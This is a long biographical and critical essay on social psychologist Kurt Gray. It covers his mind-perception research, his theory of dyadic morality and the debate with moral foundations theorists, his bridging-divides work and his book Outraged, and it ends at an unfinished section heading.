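# Kurt Gray: career and research, from mind perception to the moral psychology of AI

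## How did Kurt Gray come to study the way people perceive minds?

Kurt Gray is a social psychologist who studies how people decide what has a mind and how they judge right and wrong. He holds the Weary Foundation Endowed Chair in Social Psychology at Ohio State University and directs its Deepest Beliefs Lab, which studies morality, politics, religion and AI, according to Ohio State University's *Dr. Kurt Gray*. As a doctoral student at Harvard, he helped run a survey, and much of what he has since argued about morality and machines builds on it.

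### Waterloo, Australia, Harvard

Gray completed a BSc in psychology with a minor in earth sciences at the University of Waterloo in Canada in 2003, according to the university's *Alumni Profile*. He almost became a geophysicist, but a night trapped in the Canadian wilderness changed his mind, according to Penguin Random House's author page, *Kurt Gray*.

He then took a year off in Australia to surf and pick grapes. One afternoon, on his way back from picking, he got a call from Daniel Wegner, a Harvard psychologist he had never spoken to, who asked whether he would like to come to graduate school and "explore the mysteries of the human mind". Gray tells the story in the Next Big Idea Club interview *What Ghosts Can Teach Us About the Nature of the Mind*. He arrived at Harvard in 2004 and received his PhD in 2010.

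Wegner held a Harvard chair named after William James and had written *The Illusion of Conscious Will*. Three psychological societies gave him awards in 2011, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Daniel M. Wegner*. He produced more than 100 articles and seven books, according to *The Life of Dan Wegner*, a former student's tribute published by the Association for Psychological Science. In the association's profile *Kurt Gray*, Gray names many mentors but thanks Wegner most, for a love of "big theory, fun studies, and odd topics".

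Gray's doctoral work fits that description. Neurotree's *Kurt J. Gray, Ph.D*, an entry in a database of academic lineages, lists his dissertation as "Cruel shocks and kind massages: Pain, pleasure and perceived intention". The title concerns whether the intention people perceive in an act changes how the act physically feels, and Gray published experiments on this for both pain and pleasure.

In an experiment by Gray and Wegner (2008), each participant had a partner who was secretly working with the experimenters. The partner chose whether the participant's next task would be to judge the pitch of sounds or to rate the discomfort of an electric shock. In one condition, the participant received the task the partner had chosen. In the other, the participant received the opposite task, so a partner who chose the pitch task caused a shock without meaning to. Participants saw both the partner's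 choice and the coming task on a screen beforehand, so that neither kind of shock would come as a surprise. Pilot participants rated the chosen shocks 5.64 out of 7 for intention and the accidental ones 2.17.

The same shock hurt more when participants thought the partner meant it. The Harvard Gazette (2008) reported that participants also seemed to get used to the accidental shocks, but not to the deliberate ones.

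That left open whether intentions affect anything besides pain, and whether good ones work as well as bad ones. Gray took up both questions in *The Power of Good Intentions*. People sat on an electric massage pad switched on by either a caring partner or an indifferent computer, and they got more pleasure from the partner's identical massages, according to Medical Xpress (2012). This comparison doesn't isolate intention, because the computer was also not a person. A second test from the same work isolated intention better. Everyone got candy with a note from the person who had picked it, and only the wording differed. One version said the giver hoped the candy would make the recipient happy, and the other said the giver didn't care. The candy tasted better and sweeter with the kind note.

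In all of these experiments, the physical event stays the same, and the participant's belief about somebody else's mind produces the effect. In his other project at Harvard, Gray studied where such beliefs come from.

### The 2007 survey

*Mind perception* is psychologists' term for how people decide whether, and in what way, something has a mind. The *Mind Perception* page from Wegner's group at Harvard University starts with the easy cases (rocks and beer cans have no minds) and moves on to robots, frogs, kittens, human embryos and patients in a persistent vegetative state. People settle these cases in practice every day, though philosophers may find them puzzling.

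Researchers had generally assumed that people judge minds on a single scale, with some things having more mind and some less. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a one-page report in *Science* with Heather Gray as first author, tested that assumption with an online survey about 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each came with a picture and a few lines of description.

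Respondents chose a survey and answered the same question about all 78 possible pairs of characters. In the survey on pain, for example, they judged whether the girl was more or less able to feel pain than the chimpanzee. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities such as pain, memory or self-control, and six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

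The team averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity. They then ran a factor analysis, which combines scores that rise and fall together into a smaller number of underlying dimensions. If the characters who rank high for hunger also rank high for fear and pain, for example, the analysis treats the three capacities as measures of one dimension. The analysis reduced the 18 capacities to two dimensions.

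The team named the first dimension *experience*, the perceived capacity to feel. It covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. They named the second *agency*, the perceived capacity to plan, choose and control oneself. It covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

Respondents rated an adult human high on both agency and experience. They rated the baby high on experience but low on agency, since it has feelings but nobody holds it responsible for what it does. God had much agency and little experience. Respondents read that Kismet could perceive social signals and respond with its gaze, face, posture and babbling, and they gave it a middling amount of agency. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) put Kismet's 2007 position between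 the chimpanzee and the five-year-old on agency, and about level with the dead woman on experience. A single scale might have placed the baby and the robot near each other, somewhere below an adult, but on two scales they are close to opposites.

The ratings divide into two dimensions a little less neatly than the picture suggests. Experience alone accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for another 8%, so a single scale would have captured most of the differences. Some capacities belonged clearly to one dimension. Hunger had a loading (a measure of how closely a capacity tracks a dimension, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control showed nearly the reverse. Consciousness, with loadings of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, could have been assigned to either dimension, as could thought.

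The better argument for keeping two dimensions is that they predicted different personal judgments. When people judged which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a death, their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and only weakly with experience (0.22). When they judged which character it would be more painful to harm, their answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Each correlation is based on only 13 characters, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference between the two dimensions was statistically significant for both judgments. The other four judgments, including liking a character and thinking it had a soul, correlated with both dimensions.

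Gray and colleagues connected this to a distinction, which they trace to Aristotle, between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them. People who see agency in something tend to hold it responsible, and people who see experience in it tend to grant it rights. Gray, then a doctoral student, said in the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) that disconnecting a man in a vegetative state feels wrong if you think he still has feelings, and troubles you less if you don't. Respondents placed that man, like the fetus, around the middle on experience. In a podcast interview with Ohio State University (2026), Gray said that his idea about harm, the core of his theory of dyadic morality, had grown out of this work on other minds.

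### How many dimensions are there?

The sample was far from representative. Gray and colleagues found respondents through links from other research groups and lists of online psychology studies, so people who look for such studies are probably over-represented. The respondents were 64% female, 78% White and 70% Christian, with an average age of 30. People abandoned about a quarter of the surveys they started, and anyone could take the same survey twice. The sample's religious make-up matters most for where God was placed, since respondents with a stronger belief in an afterlife credited God with more agency than others did. Republicans saw more agency than Democrats in the fetus and less in the robot. But only 23 of 234 such comparisons were statistically significant, and about a dozen would be by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

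None of this seems to have produced the two dimensions by accident. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) repeated the study in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* and found them again, but they objected to the original design. Each 2007 survey asked respondents to compare characters on a single capacity, so experience and agency emerged from comparing the averages of different groups of people. Those asked about joy ranked the characters much as those asked about pain did, but that doesn't show that anyone thinks of joy and pain as belonging together.

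So they turned the task around. Each participant in their first study judged one character, a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. They chose these two because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, and the disagreements show which capacities travel together. Three further studies followed, the last with 431 people and 21 entities ranging from an adult human to a stapler. Every time, three clusters appeared:

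- body, which included hunger, pain, tiredness and fear;
- heart, which included embarrassment, pride, guilt and telling right from wrong;
- mind, which included remembering, seeing and working toward a goal.

These clusters don't match Gray's division. In 2007, pride counted as experience and self-restraint as agency, yet both fall under heart. When Weisman and colleagues put their own 40 capacities through the 2007 procedure, experience and agency reappeared, which is good evidence that the procedure explains the different results. They suggest that people may use both schemes, one for sorting beings and the other for thinking about what goes on inside a being. They also doubt that the first is enough for morality. In their view, an observer who asks only what the perpetrator did and what the victim felt has a skeletal understanding of the event, because what each person saw, knew and understood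 also matters.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, blamed the list of capacities. The original 18 included none about perception, several loaded almost equally on both dimensions, and agency grouped capacities as different as memory, emotion recognition and planning. With longer lists, Malle also found three dimensions, but different ones: affect, moral and mental regulation, and "reality interaction", which covers capacities such as perceiving, knowing and communicating. Experience stayed roughly the same, while agency split into two dimensions. When Malle asked people which capacities they would want a robot to have, instead of which ones it had, five dimensions fitted the answers best.

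Other researchers have defended a single dimension. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites findings of one, two and three dimensions without choosing among them. It is hard to see how anyone could choose in general, because the answer depends so much on what people are asked. The two-dimensional version is well supported as a description of how people rank different beings, but much less so as an account of what people think a mind consists of.

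Researchers still use it for the first purpose. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) acknowledge both three-part models but adopt Gray's. They had members of the public talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes. Measuring agency and experience separately revealed a difference that a single score for "mind" would have missed. Participants who had attributed more agency to AI beforehand were more willing to see the companion as a source of inspiration or self-improvement, while those who had attributed more experience to AI were more willing to imagine feeling in tune with it.

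### *The Mind Club*

Wegner had planned to write a book about mind perception by himself. He had just drafted the proposal in 2010 when doctors diagnosed him with ALS, a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and he asked Gray to finish the book if he ran out of time. Gray recalled in *Welcome to the Mind Club*, an article in the University of North Carolina's research magazine, Endeavors, that the two would sit side by side at a picture window and talk about "minds, morality, and mortality".

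Wegner died in July 2013. Gray took about three more years to finish *The Mind Club: Who Thinks, What Feels, and Why It Matters*, which came out in 2016 under both names. He told the Next Big Idea Club interviewer that he could still perceive Wegner's mind while writing the remaining chapters. He would ask himself whether a passage was what Wegner would have wanted to say, and most of the time he thought it was. Perceiving the mind of someone who has died is part of the book's subject. In one of Gray's studies, people attributed more personality after death to someone who had died awake and alert, and thought it more important to follow that person's will.

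The book's main claim is that minds are a matter of perception. The club in its title is the set of things that can think and feel, though Gray says there are really two clubs, since people tend to see animals as only feeling and corporations as only thinking. The book uses the term "cryptominds" for things, such as animals and machines, whose minds are hard for an observer to confirm or rule out.

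That claim can mean two things, and Gray has said both. In the Association for Psychological Science profile, he said there is no way of knowing whether someone else really has a mind. In the same answer, he made the bolder claim that minds are among the "things that we perceive into existence". The survey supports neither directly, because it measured what people believe about babies, robots and God and could not show whether they were right. Elsewhere, Gray accepts that people can be wrong about other minds. He told the Next Big Idea Club interviewer that people may see the head of a large company as cold and calculating when that person is in fact very sensitive to criticism and the role keeps others from noticing.

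## What is Gray's theory of moral judgment, and who disputes it?

Gray argues that people judge an act wrong when they see an intentional agent harming a vulnerable patient. He calls this theory dyadic morality because the judgment involves a pair, or dyad. It builds on the 2007 survey, which linked agency to moral agents and experience to moral patients. The main rival is moral foundations theory, whose defenders, including the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, hold that harm is only one of several distinct concerns underlying moral judgment.

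### Moral typecasting

In the survey, an adult human scored high on both agency and experience. Gray and Wegner (2009) argued in *Moral Typecasting* that people find it harder to see both in the same person when they think about a moral act. A theft, for example, has a thief and a victim, and nobody is both. In their account, people carry these roles over to other situations, so the more they see someone as a moral agent, the less they see that person as a moral patient, and vice versa. If so, a saint and a murderer should both seem less sensitive to pain than an ordinary person.

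One of their experiments tested this with an imaginary drug called Salinex. Half of the 82 participants were told that its tablets caused a few minutes of pain, and the other half that they caused a few minutes of pleasure. Participants divided three tablets between the two people in every possible pair from a list of seven: the Dalai Lama, Mother Teresa, a teacher, a radiology technician, an orphan, a rape victim and the serial killer Ted Bundy. Bundy got the most pain. The Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa came next, ahead of the teacher and the technician, and the orphan and the rape victim got the least. One participant explained that the Dalai Lama could probably cope with it, given his achievements. The order reversed when the tablets caused pleasure.

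The instructions reminded participants that some recipients might be more sensitive than others, which more or less prompted them to sort by sensitivity. Participants may also have assumed that a saint would volunteer for the pain. Another experiment avoids both problems. In one version, Jeffrey talked Michael into leaving a restaurant without paying, and in the other, into booking particular flights. Later both men tripped and scraped their hands. Participants thought Jeffrey felt less pain than Michael in the restaurant version but saw no difference in the flight version, although they thought Jeffrey had acted just as intentionally. So the effect seems to depend on doing something moral or immoral, not just on being in charge. It is small, though, at about half a point on a seven-point scale.

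Typecasting seems to contradict the survey, where agency and experience were separate dimensions. Gray and Wegner responded by rotating the two axes by 45 degrees. One new axis measures how much mind something has overall. Typecasting concerns the other, which measures whether something is more of a doer or a feeler.

The claim that villains seem to have more agency has been challenged. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports six studies in which people attributed less agency to harmful agents than to neutral or kind ones, whether the agents were people or corporations. The results may conflict partly because the two sides measured different things. Gray and Wegner mostly asked about blame, responsibility and intention, while the manuscript of the opposing work, *The Agency of Harmful Agents*, treats rationality and self-control as the marks of an agent. People can hold a killer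 fully to blame and still think the killer lacks self-control. The findings about pain still stand, but it is harder to maintain that doing evil makes someone look like more of an agent in every sense.

### From two minds to one template

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) turned the pairing into a general theory in "Mind perception is the essence of morality". They proposed that people understand every moral transgression through one mental template of an intentional agent and a suffering patient, even when the act has no obvious victim, as with violations of sexual or religious purity. People who see only half of the template fill in the other half, a process called dyadic completion. They look for a culprit when they see suffering, and for a victim when they see a wrong.

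Liane Young, a co-author of the 2012 paper, had studied how much weight people give to intention when they judge an act. The other co-author, Adam Waytz, had studied what leads people to see minds in others, including nonhumans. The Deepest Beliefs Lab's *Papers* lists him as first author of a 2010 review on the subject with Gray and Wegner. Young and Waytz also wrote the reply to the 2012 paper's critics with Gray. In his 2013 profile for the Association for Psychological Science, Gray said the paper was the publication he was proudest of, and that the range of commentaries published with it made it especially memorable.

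Many of those commentators thought the claims went beyond the evidence, and Gray later agreed in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018), the fullest statement of the theory. Its first author, Chelsea Schein, then at the University of North Carolina, had also led the main study comparing liberals and conservatives. The paper opens with a sentence containing a made-up verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers don't know what gishing is, but they condemn it anyway. Schein and Gray take this to mean that people respond to the structure of the act.

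On Schein and Gray's 2018 account, moral condemnation requires a broken norm, a negative feeling and perceived harm. A broken norm and a negative feeling are not enough without perceived harm. An adult who spits in a bowl of soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but most people would hesitate to call this immoral. Schein and Gray define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, so a fall or a natural disaster doesn't count because nobody intended it.

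On Gray's theory, people should condemn an act more when the doer has more agency, the victim is more vulnerable, and the doer more clearly caused the victim's suffering. A chief executive who hits a two-year-old in the face ranks high on all three, while a one-year-old who squashes an ant ranks low on agency and vulnerability. The third factor explains why people object less when a drug company sells a medicine to an intermediary that raises the price than when the company raises it directly.

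The bigger change was to treat harm as something people perceive. Earlier researchers had usually looked for blood, broken bones or tears. Schein and Gray count any damage that the person judging sees, including damage to a soul or to a society, so someone who believes in witchcraft can see harm in a chant. Schein and Gray also hold that people see harm quickly, without reasoning their way to it, and see some acts as more harmful than others. In one of their experiments, people took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, about 800 for prostitution and lying, and about 850 for gossip. Their judgments of immorality followed much the same order.

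Once people think an act is wrong, they also start to see harm in it, which makes it seem more wrong. In *Moralization and Harmification* (2016), Schein and Gray use this loop to explain how concepts such as bullying, trauma and prejudice have come to cover milder and milder cases.

### Arctic drilling and a burned Bible

If everyone shares one template, political disagreement must come from what people put into it. In *Outraged*, his book on political conflict, Gray uses the examples of drilling for oil in the Arctic and burning a Bible, according to *Outrage Explained* (LaFaro, 2024).

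Liberals and conservatives can agree that harming the vulnerable is wrong while disagreeing about what is vulnerable. Arctic drilling has an obvious agent, a company that plans and profits. A liberal who thinks of the Arctic as fragile also sees a patient injured by the drilling, which completes the template and makes the act look wrong. A conservative who thinks the land can withstand drilling sees an agent and an act, but hardly a victim. The positions are reversed with the Bible. A religious conservative may see God, or scripture itself, as the injured party, while a liberal who sees paper and ink finds nobody to injure.

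Gray and his co-authors call these beliefs *assumptions of vulnerability*. In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, a 2024 preprint with Gray as last author, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues tested cases similar to the two above. Four hundred Americans judged six scenarios, including one in which Congress removes environmental protections and one in which an art gallery lets visitors write swear words in a Bible. The participants also rated how vulnerable the environment, the Bible and four other targets were.

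Political orientation alone accounted for 31% of the variation in how strongly people condemned the three scenarios chosen to bother liberals, and 21% for the three chosen to bother conservatives. Adding the vulnerability ratings raised these figures by 11 and 10 percentage points. Even then, orientation still predicted the judgments, so assumptions of vulnerability explain only part of the disagreement.

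Another of their studies bears more directly on whether liberals and conservatives share a moral mind. In it, 381 people answered questions about 20 targets, from babies and dogs to dictators and corporations. The more vulnerable people thought a target was, the more immoral they considered hurting it. The link was about equally strong across the political spectrum, even though liberals and conservatives disagreed about which targets were vulnerable.

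Womick and colleagues asked 396 people to rate the vulnerability of several targets from 1 to 5. A baby and a young child averaged 4.60, the Bible and the American flag 2.38, and a frying pan and a block of concrete 1.36. Conservatives rated the Bible and the flag as more vulnerable than liberals did, and were also more inclined to call them alive. The researchers conclude that this vulnerability is more than metaphorical. That seems too strong to me if "alive" is meant literally, because the two objects averaged only 1.40 for being alive, close to the bottom of the scale, and aliveness accounted for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing them as vulnerable.

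### Can an act be wrong without a victim?

Moral foundations theorists usually list five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They argue that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give weight to all five. Their best-known evidence against the view that morality is based on harm comes from stories about acts that hurt nobody.

In The Psychologist in 2015, Schein, Gray and a colleague argued that harm is at the core of moral judgment. They were arguing against the view that people first feel an act is wrong and only later talk about harm, as a justification. That view is the natural conclusion from an unpublished 2000 study in which Haidt and colleagues told participants about a brother and sister who have consensual sex and keep it secret, and assured them that no harm followed. Participants condemned the act anyway but struggled to explain why,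 which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

Schein and Gray's main reply is that the researchers thought the story was harmless but the participants didn't. In 2015, Royzman and colleagues asked people whether they believed that the siblings' relationship would have no bad consequences. Participants did not believe it, even after the interviewers argued with them. In Haidt's own published data from 1993, 59% of adults in Philadelphia and Brazil named a victim of consensual incest, and 64% thought the act deserved punishment. Schein and Gray add that psychologists shouldn't call a story "objectively" harmless if readers see harm in it, just as no one would accept a story as objectively sad if it didn't sadden its readers.

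This is a good answer to the claim that people condemn acts they believe to be harmless, but it is weaker evidence that harm comes first. The 1993 percentages are totals, so their similarity doesn't prove that the same people named a victim and wanted punishment. Even if the same people did both, Haidt would expect people who already condemn an act to look for victims, and Gray's own theory of dyadic completion predicts the same. People also answered questions about harm at least as fast as questions about immorality, which is better evidence, though a justification could also come to mind quickly.

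A separate argument is about the cases researchers have used to study purity, such as eating a dog or masturbating while cuddling a teddy bear. These acts are strange as well as impure, and people tend to condemn strange behaviour. Young and Rebecca Saxe had earlier found that intent mattered less to people judging incest than to people judging murder, which suggested that people think about purity and harm differently. Schein and Gray answered that people consider murder worse, and that intent should matter more when there is more harm. Researchers would need to compare acts of equal severity to settle the point.

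### The charge that harm covers everything

Schein and Gray (2015) wrote in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement* that Gray's group had "disconfirmed moral foundations theory on its own terms". Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto replied on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They accused Gray's group of doing something similar to Volkswagen, which had just been caught selling diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

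These critics argue that the theory comes in two versions. In the bold version, all morality reduces to harm. In the version Gray's group tests, harm is "central", meaning more common or easier to call to mind than other concerns, which the critics say hardly anyone denies. They also argue that the theory stretches "harm" to include offences against persons, groups, institutions and souls. They add that saying conservatives see harm where liberals don't fails to explain why the two groups differ.

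Haidt, Graham and Ditto made two further complaints:

- Gray's group had attacked a caricature. It treated the foundations as sealed-off mental modules that each work alone, whereas Haidt had described them as innate tendencies that culture develops, so an act could set off several at once.
- The main study comparing liberals and conservatives was too easy to pass. Its samples had only 79 to 111 people, and it counted moderates as conservatives.

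The complaint about the samples seems right to me. Schein and Gray found few significant differences between liberals and conservatives, but small samples miss real differences, and grouping moderates with conservatives makes the two sides look more alike. The later vulnerability studies are better on both counts, because each of the main surveys had several hundred people and used a seven-point scale of political orientation.

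The critics did accept dyadic completion. They also agreed that judgments of harm are more common than judgments based on the other foundations, and admitted that some of their own writing had made the foundations sound equally important.

Gray also revised his position. The 2012 paper had said that people understand all transgressions as harm. In 2018, Schein and Gray described a statistical relationship with possible exceptions, though they expected these to be rare and unstable. They answered the charge that they had stretched the concept of harm by arguing that researchers can ask people how harmful an act seems and check whether the answers predict condemnation. The theory is testable because an act that people strongly condemned but sincerely rated as harmless would count against it, even if "harm" now means much more than it does in ordinary speech. Schein and Gray kept the more ambitious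 claim that no separate mechanism for purity exists. They treated the moral foundations as names for kinds of values, much as genres are names for kinds of music.

In the 2024 preprint, Womick and colleagues respond to the critics by challenging moral foundations theory. They call it circular because its questionnaire asks for moral judgments about topics such as sex and religion, and researchers then use the answers to explain moral judgments about the same topics. They consider the milder version of the theory, in which culture shapes innate tendencies, too vague to test. They also cite a correlation of 0.88 between the loyalty and authority foundations as a sign that the two are hardly distinct.

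Assumptions of vulnerability are meant to avoid the circularity, since whether something is easily hurt is not in itself a moral question. I doubt that the questionnaire fully avoids it. Participants judge whether a target is especially vulnerable to being harmed, to "mistreatment" and to "victimization", and the last two words suggest that someone has done wrong. Someone who thinks defacing a Bible is wrong might therefore agree that Bibles are vulnerable to mistreatment.

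Experiments are a better test because the researchers change how vulnerable a target seems and see whether moral judgments change too. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, the published and enlarged version of the preprint, report that they do. Across its twelve studies, assumptions of vulnerability explained the link between ideology and moral judgment "usually better than moral foundations". The studies had more than 6,000 participants, according to Manne (2026), in *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views*.

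The paper also partly answers the critics' question of why the two sides see harm in different places. Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and invulnerable oppressors, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, a co-author, told Manne that efforts to reduce political conflict may therefore work better if they address perceptions of who is vulnerable rather than try to change people's values.

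## Where has he worked, and what has he built there?

### Maryland and North Carolina

After finishing his PhD in 2010, Gray became an assistant professor of psychology at the University of Maryland, College Park. Short biographies often skip from Harvard to North Carolina and omit this job. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Kurt Gray*, an old biography of him as a member of its advisory board, includes it and also lists him as director of the Maryland Mind Perception and Morality Lab.

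By 2013 he had moved with his lab to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). He started there as an assistant professor, and was an associate professor by April 2019 and a full professor by November 2024, when LaFaro profiled him. He also taught organisational ethics and team processes as an adjunct professor at UNC's business school.

The lab became the Deepest Beliefs Lab around 2019. A university article from that spring still has the old name, while the 2019 entries in the lab's *News* have the new one. Several of Gray's co-authors on moral judgment trained there. Chelsea Schein finished her PhD in the lab in 2018, and Jake Womick was a postdoctoral researcher there until 2023.

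In January 2018, Guilford Press published *Atlas of Moral Psychology*, a 57-chapter volume that Gray edited with Jesse Graham. They worked together despite a dispute a few years earlier in which Graham and two other moral foundations theorists compared Gray's group to Volkswagen.

### The Center for the Science of Moral Understanding

Gray founded this centre at UNC in April 2019. It combines research on conflict between groups with research on how people judge right and wrong, to find ways for political opponents to understand each other. According to UNC-Chapel Hill's *New center will study moral divisiveness*, he wanted to start by making Thanksgiving dinner more respectful for relatives who disagree about gun control, abortion or gay marriage, and leave the national debate for later.

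The centre's initial funding was a $914,000 grant from the Charles Koch Foundation. Koch is an American industrialist and a major donor to libertarian and conservative causes. His foundation had already given Gray's lab two grants, one in 2016 to study markets and morality and one in 2017 to study the "marketplace of ideas". In *Researchers expand study of intergroup conflict, partisan division, and bridging divides* (2020), the foundation reported a further gift to the centre to fund research, course development and other projects.

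Some of the centre's money has gone to researchers elsewhere. The Center for the Science of Moral Understanding's *Initiatives* lists 15 individual scholars, from senior PhD students to people in mid-career, and another 15 people under partnerships between scientists and practitioners. The second group includes John Sarrouf of Essential Partners, an organisation that helps divided communities talk. The centre also held a conference in 2022, runs a free eight-week online summer programme, and developed an undergraduate course in which students discuss politics and religion with people who disagree with them. Anyone who wants to teach the course can get the materials from its website.

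Koch money was already controversial at UNC. In October 2019, six months after the centre opened, Jasmine Banks of the campaign group UnKoch My Campus spoke there at a conference of university professors. The Daily Tar Heel's *What Koch Foundation money means for the Universities that receive it* (2019) reported the criticisms and a reply. Banks argued that the foundation's influence can begin with a small, unconditional donation and end with interference in hiring and promotions. Sherryl Kleinman, an emeritus professor of sociology at UNC, said that people who take the money may shape their programmes to please the donor without noticing, and objected that taking it legitimises a funder of climate change denial.

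The newspaper's main example was a $3.4 million pledge to UNC's programme in philosophy, politics and economics, and its article doesn't mention Gray's centre. Michael Munger, who directed the equivalent programme at Duke University, replied that faculty applied a double standard, objecting less to donors such as George Soros. He accepted that donors almost always have some influence, but thought a gift was acceptable if it paid for what the faculty wanted to do anyway and if the faculty decided openly how to spend it.

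Gray's centre seems to pass the first half of that test. He and Schein were already arguing in 2015 that liberals and conservatives share one moral mind, a year before the first Koch grant on the lab's list. But a donor has no need to influence researchers if it picks ones whose conclusions it already likes. *From Direct to Diffuse Donor Influence*, a study of Koch contracts published by the American Association of University Professors, raises a version of this concern. Contracts up to 2013 often gave donors seats on hiring committees. Later ones often fund a named person to direct a centre, which is, according to the study, a less visible way of influencing what academic work gets done.

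### Arguing about guns with strangers

The research on bridging divides includes 15 studies led by Emily Kubin, who left Gray's lab for graduate school in 2018 and later returned as a postdoctoral researcher. In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) first asked 251 people what would make them respect an opponent's view on a moral issue. About 56% mentioned facts and statistics, and 21% mentioned personal experiences.

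To see whether they were right, the team went to public places in Chapel Hill and Durham, North Carolina, and held 153 conversations about guns. Each participant talked to a research assistant who posed as another passer-by and had memorised lines. The assistant always took the opposite side on gun policy, defending it with facts in some conversations and with a personal experience in others. Coders who didn't know the purpose of each script then rated how the participants had responded.

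Participants treated an opponent who told a personal story as more rational, showed them more respect and were more willing to engage with them. The statistics imply that respect differed by about half a standard deviation, assuming the two groups were similar in size. That is a decent effect for one short conversation with a stranger. But the assistants knew which script they were using, so they may have told the stories more warmly than the facts.

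In other studies, a story earned more respect when it was relevant to the issue, when it involved harm, and when the harm had happened to the speaker. For example, someone who had used a gun to protect their family from an intruder got more respect than someone who had taken a firearm safety course. Kubin and colleagues argue that this is because stories are harder to doubt than facts: people can answer a statistic with another statistic, but they find it hard to deny what happened to somebody. In line with this, participants doubted facts most when an opponent used them in a moral disagreement. When people already agreed, or when they disagreed about something like blenders, facts earned as much respect as stories.

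Giving facts still earns more respect than giving no reason. In a study of 1,897 people, a Black woman who disagreed with the participant about guns scored 5.40 for respect when she described a personal experience, 5.05 when she gave facts, and 4.70 when she gave no reason. The advantage of stories was less clear on television. In 137 interviews on CNN and Fox News, hosts treated opposing guests who talked about experiences as more rational, but talking about experiences had no significant overall effect on respect.

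The paper's combined estimate for respect, a difference of 1.86 standard deviations, looks too high. In the individual studies for which the paper gives average scores, the difference is between about 0.3 and 1. The direction of the result is well supported, but these smaller figures are a better guide to its size. The team studied respect and deliberately did not examine whether stories change anyone's mind.

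### *Outraged*

Gray brought this work and his theory of harm to general readers in *Outraged*, which Pantheon published in January 2025. He starts with human evolution, arguing that our ancestors were more prey than predators, since their spears were light and wobbly and they rarely ran animals to exhaustion. To illustrate how being prey feels, he describes a night in his early twenties when snow stranded his team in a forest while he was looking for natural gas near the Canadian Arctic. They woke in the dark sensing that something was watching them, and in the morning they found lynx prints all around the camp.

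Gray thinks people still scan for threats in this way, even though modern life is much safer. As severe harms become rarer, milder ones seem more serious. Social media makes this worse by showing people a constant stream of warnings. In a study with Curtis Puryear, Gray found that people who follow politics on Twitter and pay attention to numbers such as retweets reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, including outbursts of anger. This link can't show which came first, because people who already feel threatened may be more likely to watch what is spreading.

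Gray says that frightened people misread their opponents. They usually believe what he calls the "destruction narrative", that the other side wants to ruin the country or is too stupid to see that it is doing so. He wants to replace it with a "protection narrative", in which both sides are trying to keep people safe from different harms. In an interview with Deseret News (2025), he gave the example of abortion, where earlier limits can harm women and later ones can harm fetuses. He also suggested that people who see themselves as 100% the victim should try 99%, because admitting even a little responsibility makes a conversation possible.

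Gray advises connecting with the other person, inviting them to explain their view and validating what they share, to understand them rather than to win. He recommends stories of harm over statistics, and told the interviewer that facts are "the wrong kind of thing when we talk about morality". That goes further than Kubin's study, in which facts earned more respect than no reason at all. Kubin and colleagues suggest that people might begin with experiences and bring in facts once the conversation turns to policy.

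Most reviewers liked the book but had reservations:

- Publishers Weekly's *Outraged* (2024) found a solid case against the idea that opponents are out to destroy, but noted that Gray spends more time on where the harm-based mind came from than on what to do about it.
- Kirkus Reviews' *Outraged* thought Gray's lab studies made a good case for stories, but saw little evidence for his suggestion that people feel more endangered because they scroll through bad news in bed or on the toilet.
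- Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project on behavioural ethics, strongly recommended the book while calling its hope of healing political divisions "perhaps more hopeful than realistic".

The Texas review also points to a problem with relying on stories. Constant coverage of a single murder by an unauthorised immigrant may influence people more than statistics showing that unauthorised immigrants commit fewer crimes per person than US citizens. A true story can therefore leave people with a false picture. Gray's advice does little to prevent this, because how hard a story is to deny doesn't depend on how typical it is.

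Arnold Kling, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib, was more critical. He argues that the theory is a tautology, since "takes a moral stand against" can always be rewritten as "wants to reduce harm caused by". In his view, the theory's explanations rest entirely on assumptions of vulnerability, and Gray doesn't explain where those assumptions come from. Kling also cites Gray's example of a football fan who thinks a fallen player is hurt if he is on the fan's own team but faking if he is an opponent. To Kling, this suggests that group loyalty matters in its own right, which is close to what moral foundations theorists believe.

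The charge of tautology is too strong because researchers can test the theory, as Schein and Gray told earlier critics. The question about origins is harder to answer. Gray's group has since described in more detail how liberals and conservatives differ in whom they see as vulnerable, but that description doesn't explain how the difference arose. Finally, Kling objects to the remedy. Mutual understanding did not end America's conflicts with Nazi Germany or Imperial Japan, and some political conflicts may also involve more than misunderstanding.

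### Ohio State

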